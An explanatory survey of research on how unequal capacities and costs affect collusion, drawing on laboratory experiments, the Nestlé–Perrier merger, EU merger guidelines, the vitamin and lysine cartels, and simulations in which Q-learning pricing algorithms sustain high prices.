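Strictly speaking, the capacity model predicts no difference between these markets. The discount factor of 0.83 exceeds all four thresholds, so every group was patient enough to charge 100 throughout. Fonseca and Normann instead use δ* to rank the markets by how hard collusion should be. They describe this as standard practice but "arguably only a rough interpretation of the theories".

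The equal groups also didn't behave much like cartels. All the sellers in a group chose the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and that price was 100 in only two of them. No group charged a uniform price in two consecutive periods. Their prices were also largely consistent with sellers thinking only about the current period, because the one-shot equilibrium involves random prices that can go up to 100, and only 6 of the 660 prices in the equal markets fell outside its range. Fonseca and Normann acknowledge that the high average prices there may not be evidence of collusion.

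Participants in the unequal markets often priced below that range. In the 268/134 market, 90 of the 516 prices were below the range's lower bound of 61.94. In the 160/134/108 market, 203 of the 567 prices were below the lower bound of 36.25.

These low prices fit poorly with the theory's explanation of why inequality hinders collusion, which relies on the largest seller's option of charging leftover buyers the top price. The people who played that seller rarely used this option. In the one-shot equilibrium of the 268/134 market, the large seller charges 100 half the time. In the experiment, it did so only 11% of the time, and its median price was 74. Prices moved in the direction the capacity model predicts, but it is far from clear that the model correctly explains why.

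Unequal capacity can raise prices in the laboratory too. Gomez-Martinez, like Fonseca and Normann, discusses a 1994 experiment by Davis and Holt with three large sellers and two small ones. Davis and Holt redivided the capacity so that the large sellers could profitably raise their prices without anyone's cooperation. This affected prices more than reducing the number of sellers did. But the large sellers were equal to one another, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one cartel member is much harder to punish than the rest.

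### When the disadvantaged player spoils cooperation

Inequality can also hinder cooperation when nobody has a capacity limit. In *Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets*, Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992) had pairs of people choose how much to produce in each of at least 35 periods. In 19 pairs both sellers had low costs, in 21 both had high costs, and in 25 one seller had low costs and the other high. The mixed pairs cooperated less and took longer to reach stable output levels.

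*An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric* (Mason, 2018) reanalyzes the data to estimate the outputs that the sellers eventually settled on. The price was 4 minus 1/24 of total output. Each unit cost a low-cost seller nothing to produce and a high-cost seller 0.5.

| Pair | One-shot output | Estimated long-run output | Cut in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
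| Both low-cost | 32 each | 29.2 each | 9% |
| Low-cost seller with a high-cost rival | 36 and 24 | 33.2 and 24.5 | 4% |

In the mixed pairs, only the low-cost seller restricted its output, and it gained nothing by doing so. At these outputs it would earn about 53 per period, compared with 54 in the one-shot equilibrium, while its rival's profit would rise from 24 to about 27. Mason concludes that the small, high-cost seller spoils the cooperation. But the estimate for that seller is very imprecise, with a standard error of 4.3 units, so we can't tell from the data whether it produced more than its one-shot output.

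Mason expected the large seller to be harder to keep in the agreement because, in the model, it needs more than its usual share of sales to stay. Mason offers two possible explanations for the opposite result. Participants may dislike unequal earnings, or small sellers may be less patient. If participants dislike inequality, the small seller wants to catch up and the large one is more willing to give way.

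*Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2007) found a similar pattern in a much simpler setting. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Participants played the game 40 times with the same partner. Unequal payoffs significantly reduced cooperation, and the players with the lower payoffs were more likely to defect after both had cooperated.

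These experiments don't test the capacity model. As Fonseca and Normann point out, two sellers with different constant costs would earn the most together if the high-cost one shut down, which it won't agree to without compensation. The sellers therefore have no obvious arrangement to aim for. With unequal capacities and equal costs, all the sellers can see that 100 is the best price. However, the results suggest that a sense of unfairness, which the capacity model leaves out, can damage cooperation separately from any seller's power to punish.

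### Letting the sellers talk

If unequal sellers struggle because they can't find an arrangement that suits everyone, talking should help them more than it helps equal sellers. Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal (2013) report evidence of this in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*. They let some groups announce non-binding prices and let others write freely to each other. With announcements, only pairs of equal sellers coordinated on a high price. Unequal sellers also charged more when they could make announcements, but showed little sign of coordinating. When sellers could write freely, both equal and unequal groups coordinated on high prices. Written messages helped more than announcements did, especially for unequal sellers and larger groups, which fits Garrod and Olczak's argument that unequal groups gain more from forming an explicit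 cartel.

*Partial Cartels and Mergers with Heterogeneous Firms* (Gomez-Martinez, 2017) combined unequal capacities with a chat that sellers could choose to join. Its theory is a variation on Bos and Harrington's model of partial cartels. At the University of Amsterdam, 176 students played in 64 markets. Each market had 120 buyers who would pay up to 10, and a total capacity of 270 units. Half the markets had six sellers, with capacities of 80, 70, 60, 20, 20 and 20. The other half represented the same market after a merger between the seller with 70 units and one of the small sellers, which left capacities of 90, 80, 60, 20 and 20.

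Every five rounds, each seller decided whether to pay 20 points to chat for up to five minutes with the other sellers who had paid. Afterwards, all sellers could set any price.

The merger doesn't reduce any seller's exposure to punishment, because the seller's rivals can serve all 120 buyers before and after the merger. A cartel of all the sellers needs a discount factor of 0.56 in either case. But the merger makes a partial cartel less stable. Outsiders sell everything they can make, so a cartel has buyers left only if its members own more than 150 of the 270 units of capacity.

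Before the merger, the three large sellers have 210 units. If the seller with 60 units left, the other two would have exactly 150 units and no buyers, so all three are needed. After the merger, the three large sellers have 230 units. The seller with 60 can now leave and undercut the other two, who would still have 170 units and could continue without it.

After the merger, the two largest sellers could form a stable cartel on their own, but it would be unattractive to them. They would need a discount factor of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the three large sellers before the merger. They would share only 20 buyers, and the larger would earn about 106 per round, while the outsider with 60 units would earn 540 by charging 9. In the pre-merger cartel, the three members would each earn between 171 and 229, and each small outsider would earn 180.

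The participants never formed the cartel of the two largest sellers, which Gomez-Martinez suggests they may have found unfair. The sellers in a market never all charged 10 in the same round, and everyone joined the chat on only 11 of 192 occasions. Partial cartels appeared in half of the markets. Before the merger, most of these cartels included only large sellers, while after it most included both large and small ones.

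The merger made these cartels less durable. In markets where a cartel emerged, its members kept to the agreement for an average of 8.9 of the 15 rounds before the merger and 4.8 after it. Prices were about 20% lower after the merger, but the difference was not statistically significant. In markets where the sellers in the chat owned enough capacity for a cartel, prices were 30% lower, which was significant. But that comparison selects markets by what the participants chose to do, and it has only eight independent observations for each version.

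The merger made collusion more fragile even though it left fewer sellers. Price wars could still wipe out any seller's profit, so weaker punishment can't be the reason. Gomez-Martinez attributes the change to a stronger temptation to cheat on the available cartels and a less equal division of their profits. The result also comes from games of a fixed length, in which purely self-interested players should never collude.

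### Changing only the power to punish

Moving capacity between sellers changes both how much each can gain by cheating and how severely the others can punish it. Some experiments that don't involve markets vary only the power to punish. They let participants pay to fine one another after each round, and some participants can impose a larger fine for the same price.

In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) used a public-goods game with groups of four. Each member receives some money and decides how much to put into a common account. The group earns more when people contribute, but each member earns more by keeping their money. After seeing everyone's contribution, members can buy punishment points. Each point costs the buyer one unit of money and takes more than one unit from its target.

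In two versions of the game, all four members' points did equal damage. In four others, one member's points did more damage than those of the other three. Nikiforakis and colleagues saw reasons to expect that a strong member could either help or hurt cooperation. That member could discipline free riders without waiting for the others to share the cost, but would also have less to fear from them, and the group would depend on that one person's willingness to punish.

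Nikiforakis and colleagues found that groups with unequal punishment power were as cooperative and efficient as equal groups with the same average power. They also found that strong members contributed about as much as weak ones, but punished more and earned more. Strong members interested only in money should have free ridden the most, since the others had less power to punish them.

*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) studied pairs, which makes it easier to see who responds to whom. The 120 participants at University College London each played two prisoner's dilemmas of 50 rounds, one with an equally strong partner and one with a stronger or weaker partner. In each round, both players earned 1 if they both cooperated and nothing if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator lost 2. Players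 could also sit out a round.

After each round, a player could pay 1 to fine the other. The fine was 1 if a weak player imposed it and 4 if a strong player did. The gain from defecting against a cooperator was always 2, so only a strong player's fine was large enough to cancel it.

| Player | Partner | Cooperated | Fined a defector after cooperating | Fined a cooperating partner that had fined it the round before |
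|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 70% | 25% | 0% |
| Weak | Strong | 77% | 31% | 21% |
| Strong | Weak | 78% | 59% | 0% |
| Strong | Strong | 84% | 39% | 24% |

Both weak and strong players cooperated more when their partner was strong. The unequal pairs cooperated about 77% of the time, the same as the average of the weak pairs and the strong pairs. As in the public-goods experiment, cooperation depended on the total amount of punishment power, and dividing that power unequally did not visibly reduce cooperation.

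Fines didn't make defectors more likely to cooperate. A strong player who had defected against a strong, cooperating partner cooperated in the next round 71% of the time if the partner didn't impose a fine, but only 22% of the time if the partner did. In the other pairings, such a fine had no discernible effect. Defectors responded mainly to whether the partner had cooperated, switching to cooperation 48% of the time if the partner had cooperated and 10% of the time if the partner had also defected.

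Bone and colleagues suspected that the all-or-nothing choice might have hidden an effect, since a fine couldn't make defectors more cooperative if they were already going to return to cooperation. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, by Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016), describes a second experiment, in which 120 people chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Both players earned 1 for every second until one of them stopped, and the one who stopped first received a bonus of 6. Strong players could now impose a fine of 6, enough to cancel the bonus.

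Again, the fines had no discernible effect on how much a player cooperated next, and players often retaliated against them. Weak players still cooperated longer with strong partners (a median of 3.3 seconds) than with weak ones (2.5 seconds). Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of a heavy fine may encourage cooperation even if an actual fine doesn't.

This roughly fits the theory of collusion, in which punishments only have to deter cheating before it happens. The retaliation is harder to reconcile with the theory, in which deviators go along with their punishment. In the 2015 experiment, players fined by a strong partner retaliated about a fifth of the time, even though that partner was cooperating.

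Unequal groups face easier conditions in these experiments than they would in a market, because a fine costs every punisher the same, whereas a price war costs a large seller more than a small one. In both of Bone and colleagues' experiments, strong players punished more readily than weak ones.

Second, players don't need the fines to sustain cooperation. In the 2015 game, either player can stop cooperating for good after a defection. The defector then gains 2 once and loses 1 in every later round, so this threat is enough to deter defection if δ is at least 2/3. Weak and strong players can make the threat equally well. The closest equivalent in a market is a return to ordinary competition, and unequal capacity weakens that threat.

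## Records of real cartels and merger cases

Experimenters know every seller's capacity in a laboratory market, but real firms often keep theirs secret. When Compte and colleagues applied their model to Nestlé's 1992 takeover of Perrier, they had to estimate the firms' capacities from scattered details in the European Commission's decision, which omitted the exact figures.

### Nestlé's takeover of Perrier

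Three companies dominated the French bottled water market in 1991. Perrier sold 1,885 million litres, BSN (later renamed Danone) sold 1,208 million, and Nestlé sold 897 million. Smaller producers sold 1,258 million in total. The three companies' capacities were much less equal than their sales. Compte and colleagues estimate that Perrier could have supplied at least 13,700 million litres a year, more than twice what the whole market bought. Nestlé and BSN could each supply about 1,800 million, a third of the market.

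Nestlé planned to buy Perrier and then sell Volvic, one of Perrier's main sources, to BSN. If Nestlé had kept Volvic, it would have had about 53% of the market, and the Commission would probably have objected to such a dominant firm. After the sale, Nestlé and BSN would have had 38% each.

The Commission rejected both versions of the takeover. It concluded that Nestlé would dominate the market alone in the unequal version and jointly with BSN in the equal one. It approved the takeover, including the sale of Volvic, after Nestlé promised to sell several brands and 3,000 million litres of capacity to a new competitor.

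| Market structure | Capacities as a fraction of market size M | δ* |
|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | Perrier above 1, Nestlé 0.34, BSN 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Merger, with Volvic sold to BSN | Nestlé above 1, BSN above 1 | 0.50 |
| Merger, with Nestlé keeping Volvic | Nestlé above 1, BSN 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Approved version, with Volvic sold to BSN and a new third seller | Nestlé above 1, BSN above 1, new seller 0.57 | 0.61 |

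Selling Volvic to BSN makes collusion easier because it lets BSN punish Nestlé more harshly. Without Volvic, BSN can serve only about a third of the buyers. If the two firms divide sales in proportion to relevant capacity, the harshest price war that Nestlé would take part in costs it only about 12% of its collusive profit. With Volvic, BSN can serve every buyer and wipe out Nestlé's profit. The sale also makes cheating more tempting for Nestlé, whose gain from undercutting rises from 34% to 100% of its normal sales, but the punishment increases by much more.

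Compte and colleagues suggest that Nestlé may have offered to sell Volvic to BSN both so it could say publicly that it was avoiding a dominant position and to make collusion easier.

The new third seller partly reverses this effect. It can't serve the whole market, but it is another cartel member that might cheat, so the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.61. That is close to the pre-merger value of 0.59, so the Commission's remedy left collusion about as difficult as before. If Nestlé had kept Volvic, the market would have been very unequal, which would have raised the threshold to 0.75 and made collusion harder.

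Compte and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the Commission preferred the remedy. It may have feared that Nestlé would go to court over whether merger law covered joint dominance at all, and so settled for a solution Nestlé could accept. Or it may have looked only at the number of large sellers and overlooked how capacity was divided among them.

### How much weight the thresholds can bear

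Compte and colleagues use these thresholds only to rank the four market structures. If firms could change their prices only every few months, for example, each threshold would be higher but the order would stay the same.

They also leave out the smaller producers, which together sold slightly more than BSN. The Commission considered these producers too small and scattered to restrain the national brands. If they would have sold the same amount whatever the large firms did, the large firms were competing for a market of 3,990 million litres. For that market, the formulas give thresholds of 0.53 before the merger, 0.50 with Volvic sold, 0.69 with Volvic kept and 0.64 for the approved version. The four cases rank in the same order as before, but the remedy looks better because it now makes collusion clearly harder than it was before the merger.

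The firms' actual sales weren't proportional to their capacities either. Perrier had 47% of the three firms' sales before the merger, while proportional shares would have given it 53% in this narrower market. Using the actual shares raises the pre-merger threshold from 0.53 to 0.58, because Perrier has more to gain by cheating.

It is harder to say whether buyers would have been better off if Nestlé had kept Volvic. Compte and colleagues describe the approved version as less attractive for competition, but with Volvic, Nestlé would have faced only a small BSN and had little reason to compete. In the model's one-shot equilibrium, the average price would then be 80% to 88% of the most buyers would pay, depending on which of the two market sizes applies. Under the approved version, the price would fall to cost if the sellers competed.

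Suppose the firms are patient enough to collude under the remedy but not if Nestlé keeps Volvic. Buyers then pay the full price under the remedy and 12% to 20% less without it. If the firms fail to collude, however, the remedy saves buyers far more than that. In this calculation, the remedy is therefore the better choice unless the probability of collusion is at least 80%. The threshold would be lower in practice because competition rarely pushes prices all the way down to cost, but the example still shows that making collusion harder does not necessarily lower prices.

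The Commission believed competition was weak even before the merger, citing years of parallel prices, high margins over production costs, and a large gap between the prices of national brands and local spring waters. The capacity model gives another possible reason for the high margins. Perrier's two rivals couldn't serve the whole market, so the model's average price without collusion is between 19% and 53% of the maximum.

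All these figures are predictions about what the firms could sustain, based on estimated capacities and a simple model of buyers. Testing them would require the prices the firms charged before and after the takeover.

### Where the Commission expects collusion

Nestlé–Perrier was the Commission's test case for the idea that it could block a merger because several firms would dominate a market together. In *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers*, Davies, Olczak and Coles (2010) studied how the Commission used this idea. They found that it seriously discussed possible tacit collusion in 62 of 2,425 mergers it decided between 1990 and 2004. These 62 mergers affected 386 separate markets, usually because the firms sold the same products in several countries.

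The Commission intervened in 44 of these markets because it expected collusion, and in 74 because it expected one firm to dominate. It did not intervene in the other 268. In 154 of those, it explained that a condition necessary for harm was missing, for example because new firms could enter easily, buyers were powerful enough to resist higher prices, or rivals couldn't see each other's prices.

The Commission expected collusion among more than two large firms only once, in the Airtours package-holiday merger, and the court later rejected its reasoning in that case. The Commission was also much more likely to expect collusion when the two largest firms had similar market shares.

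Davies and colleagues left out the 154 markets where a necessary condition was missing, and could then predict 80% of the Commission's decisions from two numbers, the combined market share of the two largest firms and the ratio between their shares. The Herfindahl index is a poor substitute for these numbers because it can't distinguish some equal markets from unequal ones. A market split 50/50 has the same index as one split 67/17/17, although the first looks like a candidate for collusion and the second like single-firm dominance.

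These decisions show what the Commission believed, and Davies and colleagues warn that those beliefs may be wrong. The decisions also can't independently support the theory of collusion, because the Commission relied on much the same theory to make them.

Market shares can also mislead about a firm's power to punish. Before the merger, Perrier sold about one and a half times as much water as BSN but had more than seven times the capacity. An authority that looked only at sales would have badly underestimated how unequal the two firms' capacities were.

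### New guidelines for European mergers

The Commission's 2004 merger guidelines emphasised how similar the firms are, whether they can see each other's prices, and how much spare capacity they have. Davies and colleagues note that the guidelines were ambivalent about spare capacity, since firms can use it either to punish or to cheat.

On 7 December 2026 the European Commission adopted new merger guidelines for mergers that companies notify from the start of 2027. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), they update the guidance on coordination, the Commission's usual word for collusion after a merger.

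In April, the European Commission (2026) consulted on a draft that allowed more explicitly for coordination among unequal firms and took a broad view of punishment. ERT (2026), a lobby group for large European companies, published a marked-up copy of the draft, in which the prospect of a return to normal competition is enough to deter cheating "in most cases".

Very unequal markets are an important exception in the capacity model. If Nestlé had kept Volvic, it would have lost only about an eighth of its collusive profit in a return to normal competition. An authority that assumed this loss was enough to sustain collusion would overestimate the risk of collusion and might give too little attention to the more obvious problem that Nestlé could charge high prices without anyone's cooperation.

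Other parts of the draft fit the theory better. In ERT's copy, punishments are particularly credible if they hurt the cheating firm without costing the punisher much. Firms can also retaliate with special offers to selected customers, or in a different market from the one where the cheating occurred. These options could matter a great deal when firms are unequal. A large seller that would lose too much by cutting all its prices might be willing to target a small rival's best customers, and a firm with little capacity in one market might be able to hurt its rival in another.

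The draft doesn't require the Commission to show that firms have ever threatened or punished one another. Merger cases therefore provide little evidence of how punishment works in practice, and we need cartel records to study it.

### Threats among vitamin producers

Around 1990 the Swiss drug company Roche and 20 other producers formed cartels in 16 categories of vitamins and related products. American courts and European authorities later obtained detailed evidence of how these cartels worked. Igami and Sugaya (2021) used this evidence in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* to estimate whether the members would have gained by cheating.

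The cartels for vitamins A and E froze members' market shares at their 1988 levels. Every autumn, senior managers forecast the next year's demand and converted each company's share into tonnes. Lower-level managers met every three months to compare sales figures. They could check these figures against customs statistics, because each company made a given vitamin at only one or two plants, usually in its home country. A sudden rise in a country's exports would point to a particular company.

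This system let the members tell cheating from low demand without the price wars of Garrod and Olczak's model. But a member could cheat for up to three months before the others noticed. Igami and Sugaya include this delay in their calculations.

The vitamin C cartel had four members: Roche, BASF and Merck in Europe, and Takeda in Japan. The records describe several threats:

- Takeda complained that the Europeans weren't following its price increase and said it would "react" if they didn't.
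- According to BASF, the three Europeans told Takeda to reduce its sales or they would leave the cartel. Takeda gave in and accepted a smaller quota.
- When Takeda argued that it was unreasonable to keep the 1990 shares, Roche warned that BASF and Merck would respond to any cut in their quotas by abandoning the scheme and would "bring chaos to the market with their low prices".

These are all fairly simple threats to stop cooperating. The members didn't write down a plan for punishing each possible cheat, and Igami and Sugaya found nothing like a full price war except when a cartel broke up permanently. The evidence fits a threat to return to ordinary competition much better than it fits the tailored punishments theorists have designed.

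The companies also seem to have missed an obvious way to strengthen their threats. Roche and several of the others competed in many of the same vitamin markets, so they could have punished cheating in one by cutting prices in all of them. Igami and Sugaya found no sign that they planned to do this. Retaliation in other markets is possible, as the Commission's draft guidelines state, but even a group well placed to use it may not do so.

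### Why the vitamin C cartel collapsed

Six of the 16 cartels collapsed in 1994 or 1995. The other ten lasted until prosecutors closed in on them in 1999. This gives a rare chance to compare failed and lasting collusion among many of the same companies.

The vitamin C cartel collapsed in August 1995 after new producers entered the market in China. Chinese researchers had discovered a cheaper way to make vitamin C in the 1980s, one that also worked in smaller plants. The state at first tightly controlled exports but then began to encourage production, and more than 20 firms had entered by 1995. Growth in world demand had also slowed.

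As outsiders took more of the market, the vitamin C cartel's members had less to lose if collusion ended. Igami and Sugaya estimate that by the time the cartel collapsed, at least one member probably stood to gain by cheating. In the cartels for vitamins A and E and beta carotene, every member was still better off cooperating in 1999. According to *Collusion Course*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about this research, the vitamin C cartel might have survived if it had faced new competitors or weak demand, but not both.

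The estimates assume that companies value profit a year from now at about 80% of the same profit today. This implies an interest rate of 25% a year, far more than a large drug company would normally pay to borrow. The figure may make sense if the companies also thought the cartel might end for other reasons, but a more patient group would have taken longer to break up. The contrast between vitamin C and the other vitamins is more convincing than the exact date of collapse that the model predicts.

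Igami and Sugaya also simulated mergers in the vitamin C market. BASF bought Takeda's vitamin business in 2001. If it had done so before the cartel began, the members would have had more reason to cooperate. The merger would still have helped the cartel if it had reduced the combined firm's costs by 5%, but a reduction of more than about 25% would have made the cartel less stable, because the merged firm's interests would have differed too much from those of its high-cost rivals.

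In other simulated mergers too, the effect on collusion depends on which firm disappears. Removing the firm with the highest costs makes the remaining firms more alike and tends to help collusion, while removing one with medium costs makes them less alike and tends to hurt it. Inequality can break a cartel even if it gives some members more reason to cooperate, because the cartel fails if any one member has a reason to cheat.

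These results support the general claim that inequality makes collusion harder, but they don't test the capacity model, because the firms in Igami and Sugaya's model differ in their costs and choose how much to produce. The negative effects of inequality also come from simulations. The real vitamin C cartel collapsed because of changes in supply and demand, and no observed merger shows what a different set of members would have done.

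### Spare capacity as a bargaining weapon

The lysine cartel is a more direct example of a company using its capacity as a threat. Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed. The American company Archer Daniels Midland entered the market in 1991 with a very large plant, and the price roughly halved by the following year. The company then formed a cartel with its Asian rivals.

In 1993, during a dispute over how to divide sales, Archer Daniels Midland's executives threatened to flood the market unless the other cartel members accepted the company's demands. One of its managers was secretly recording the talks for the FBI. The companies settled the dispute, and the cartel continued until FBI agents raided Archer Daniels Midland's offices in 1995.

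In theory, a large seller may be reluctant to start a price war because it has the most sales to lose. But Archer Daniels Midland had just been through one, so its rivals had good reason to take its threat seriously. In most of the models, punishment serves only to deter cheating, whereas Archer Daniels Midland was also trying to win a bigger quota. Since a member whose quota is small for its capacity is more tempted to cheat, the others may be wise to grant it a bigger one.

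Some cartels avoid this argument by tying quotas to capacity from the start. Bos and Harrington mention a Norwegian cement cartel and several German cartels of the early twentieth century that did so. The vitamin cartels tied quotas to past sales instead, and Takeda complained that the shares were out of date.

### How often sellers stay outside

Outsiders like the Chinese vitamin producers are common. Bos and Harrington cite a study of 54 well-known international cartels, 53 of which left out at least one seller. In a sample of American cartel cases from 1963 to 1972, about two-thirds of the 45 cartels with market share data were incomplete.

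Firms outside the cartel were sometimes substantial competitors. The members of the citric acid cartel made only 60% of the world's supply when they started colluding in the early 1990s. A European cartel in industrial tubes controlled 75% to 85% of production for 13 years and left out at least two significant producers. The vitamin B1 cartel's share of the world market fell from 70% to 52% in three years as Chinese production grew.

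These figures fit Bos and Harrington's theory better than the model of Compte and colleagues, in which every seller belongs to the cartel. Still, a count of partial cartels is weak evidence of why the outsiders stayed out. Some may have preferred to sell at full capacity while the cartel kept the price high, as in Bos and Harrington's theory. Others may have been new to the market, unwilling to break the law, or too numerous to organise. The vitamin C producers in China were probably hard to include because there were so many. A cartel that controls 95% of sales also counts as partial, just like one that controls 60%.

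### What the cartel records leave out

Most of this evidence comes from cartels that were caught. If firms tend to form cartels where tacit collusion fails, as Davies and Olczak suggest, the records will overrepresent groups of unequal firms.

Records of prosecuted cartels can mislead about which sellers collude more often, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 markets with equal sellers and 100 with unequal sellers. In the equal markets, 60 groups of sellers collude tacitly, without communicating, and another 10 form cartels. In the unequal markets, where tacit collusion is harder, only 10 groups collude tacitly but 40 form cartels. If the authorities catch one cartel in five, they will prosecute 2 cartels of equal sellers and 8 of unequal sellers. Four-fifths of the known cartels then have unequal sellers, although equal sellers collude in more markets (70 compared with 50).

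This could explain why, as Davies and colleagues point out, known cartels often have many unequal members, while the Commission's concern in merger cases is with pairs of similar firms. In vitamin C, at least, Roche seems to have first tried to raise prices without a cartel. Before the cartel began, it told BASF that it had been trying for four or five years, with little success.

The timing of a prosecution can also distort comparisons of how long cartels last. The surviving vitamin cartels ended after the French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to the American authorities in January 1999, around the time its drugs division was proposing to merge with Hoechst. Roche and BASF soon pleaded guilty and agreed to pay fines totaling $725 million. We don't know how long these cartels would have lasted if Rhône-Poulenc had not confessed.

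A cartel that breaks up before anyone notices it usually leaves no public record. The six vitamin cartels that collapsed on their own are especially valuable because they came to light along with the cartels that survived, so Igami and Sugaya could compare the two groups. They still couldn't observe producers who considered forming a cartel and decided against it.

Merger files are also incomplete. Companies may never propose a merger they expect the Commission to block, and the Commission seriously considered tacit collusion in only about one merger in forty. When it blocks or changes a merger, nobody finds out whether its prediction about the original proposal was right.

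Tacit collusion is harder to study than explicit collusion because it is generally legal and leaves no minutes or confessions, but public inquiries occasionally provide evidence. In 1986 Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission reported on white salt, a market supplied almost entirely by ICI and British Salt. The two companies had raised their prices in parallel for years while both had idle capacity.

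## Simulations with learning pricing algorithms

Researchers who simulate a market with pricing algorithms can look up how each program would respond to any situation, including a rival undercutting its price. Nobody could do this for ICI and British Salt when they raised their prices in parallel.

### How a Q-learning agent sets prices

Much of this research uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it can charge. Usually the situation is just the prices that all sellers charged in the previous period. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the agent updates the cell it has just used:

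new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

Here w is the weight the agent gives to new experience. Suppose a cell holds 6.00, the agent earns 0.30, and the highest estimate in the new situation is 6.10. With w = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the cell rises to 6.01.

At first the agent picks prices at random so that it tries every cell. These experiments become rarer over time, and eventually the agent always charges the price with the highest estimate. It receives no information about how demand works and no instruction to collude.

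### High prices and retaliation

The best-known simulations are in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Their main market has two identical sellers with no capacity limits. The products differ slightly, so a cheaper seller doesn't win every customer. Each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.93. With 15 possible prices, each agent's table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The agents usually took between 400,000 and several million periods to settle on a stable rule.

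On average, the algorithms earned 85% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring. This share, called the profit gain, was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other agent responded by cutting its price to about 1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first agent's discounted profit by 3% to 4%, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

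They saw this as collusion sustained by punishment, and other results supported that view. The profit gain fell to 16% when δ was 0.35, and it was also small when the agents couldn't remember past prices. After a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would be strange if prices were simply drifting back to their usual level.

### Unequal costs

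Calvano and colleagues also made one seller's product cheaper to produce. The other seller's cost stayed at 1.

| Cheaper seller's unit cost | Its market share under competition | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 85% |
| 0.75 | 59% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 71% |

Inequality reduced the gain from collusion, but not by much. Differences in demand for the two products had a similar effect.

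The high-cost seller gained more from collusion, relative to its competitive profit, as in Mason's experiment with people. Joint profit would be highest if the high-cost seller gave up sales to the low-cost seller, but it might then earn less than by competing. Calvano and colleagues conclude that inequality doesn't make coordination harder for the agents, but leads them to arrangements that don't maximise joint profit.

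The test provides little evidence about unequal power to punish, because either seller could still expand to take customers from the other, and the profit figures don't show whether one was harder to punish than the other.

### Does the retaliation deter cheating?

The audit in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* used the same market with equal sellers. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs of agents, froze their tables and repeated the forced price cut. As before, the rival usually retaliated and prices recovered. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

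They then asked whether a threat is needed to explain the recovery. Once the tables are frozen, this period's two prices determine the next period's. There are only 225 combinations, so the prices must eventually repeat. In 89% of the trained pairs, every starting combination led to the same final prices or the same cycle of prices. Such a pair will return to its usual prices after any disturbance, whatever caused it.

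As a baseline, the researchers filled the tables of another 1,024 pairs of agents with random numbers. With these untrained agents, prices returned to their earlier level after 70% of forced changes, compared with 99% for the trained agents. Training also made the return nearly three times as fast. Because prices often returned without any learning, a return to high prices is not in itself evidence of a punishment scheme.

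The trained agents also retaliated against price increases. When the researchers forced one agent to charge the monopoly price, the other usually cut its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51. A collusive scheme could in theory punish any departure from the usual price, but no known human cartel has done so.

In the forced-cut test, the cheat undercuts once and then returns to its learned rule. For the most direct test of incentives, the researchers held one agent's learned rule fixed and calculated the most profitable plan its partner could follow, taking all of the fixed agent's reactions into account. This plan earned 17.5% more on average than the partner's own learned rule. Both agents were already doing the best they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

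A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Two agents each earn 0.30 per period while colluding, and an agent that undercuts the other earns 0.40 for one period. If it then follows its learned rule, prices take five periods to recover and it earns 0.25 in each, so undercutting lowers its total profit. But if a different response would bring the rival's price back up after one period at 0.25, the agent could undercut every other period and earn 0.325 on average.

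The retaliation therefore deters a crude form of cheating but not the most profitable one. According to the audit, prices stay high because the agents stop experimenting before they discover the most profitable way to cheat.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Calvano and colleagues that both agents were playing best responses in about half of their simulations. The researchers attribute the difference to the earlier test, which considered only one-step changes, after which the agent returned to its own rule. The length of training may also matter. When they trained five pairs until the agents' rules stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to establish the effect of longer training.

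The audit also leaves part of the original case for punishment unanswered, because it kept the discount factor δ and the agents' memory fixed. If threats have no effect, it is unclear why shorter memories and lower discount factors reduce collusion so much. One possible reason is that changing δ also changes how quickly the agents learn.

Whatever sustains the high prices doesn't transfer easily to another market. When the researchers paired agents from different training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar collapse, but their agents kept learning, and prices largely recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

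### Removing the retaliation

If threats keep prices high, removing them should bring prices down. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tried to remove them by changing the agents' rewards. They compared the prices an agent charges after its rival has priced high with those it charges after its rival has priced low, and subtracted more from the agent's reward the more these differed. An agent that ignored its rival's last price received no penalty.

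They also fed the agents made-up experiences in which undercutting went unpunished. The penalty and these experiences together cut the profit gain from 88% to almost zero. The penalty alone reduced it only partly, and the experiences alone had little effect.

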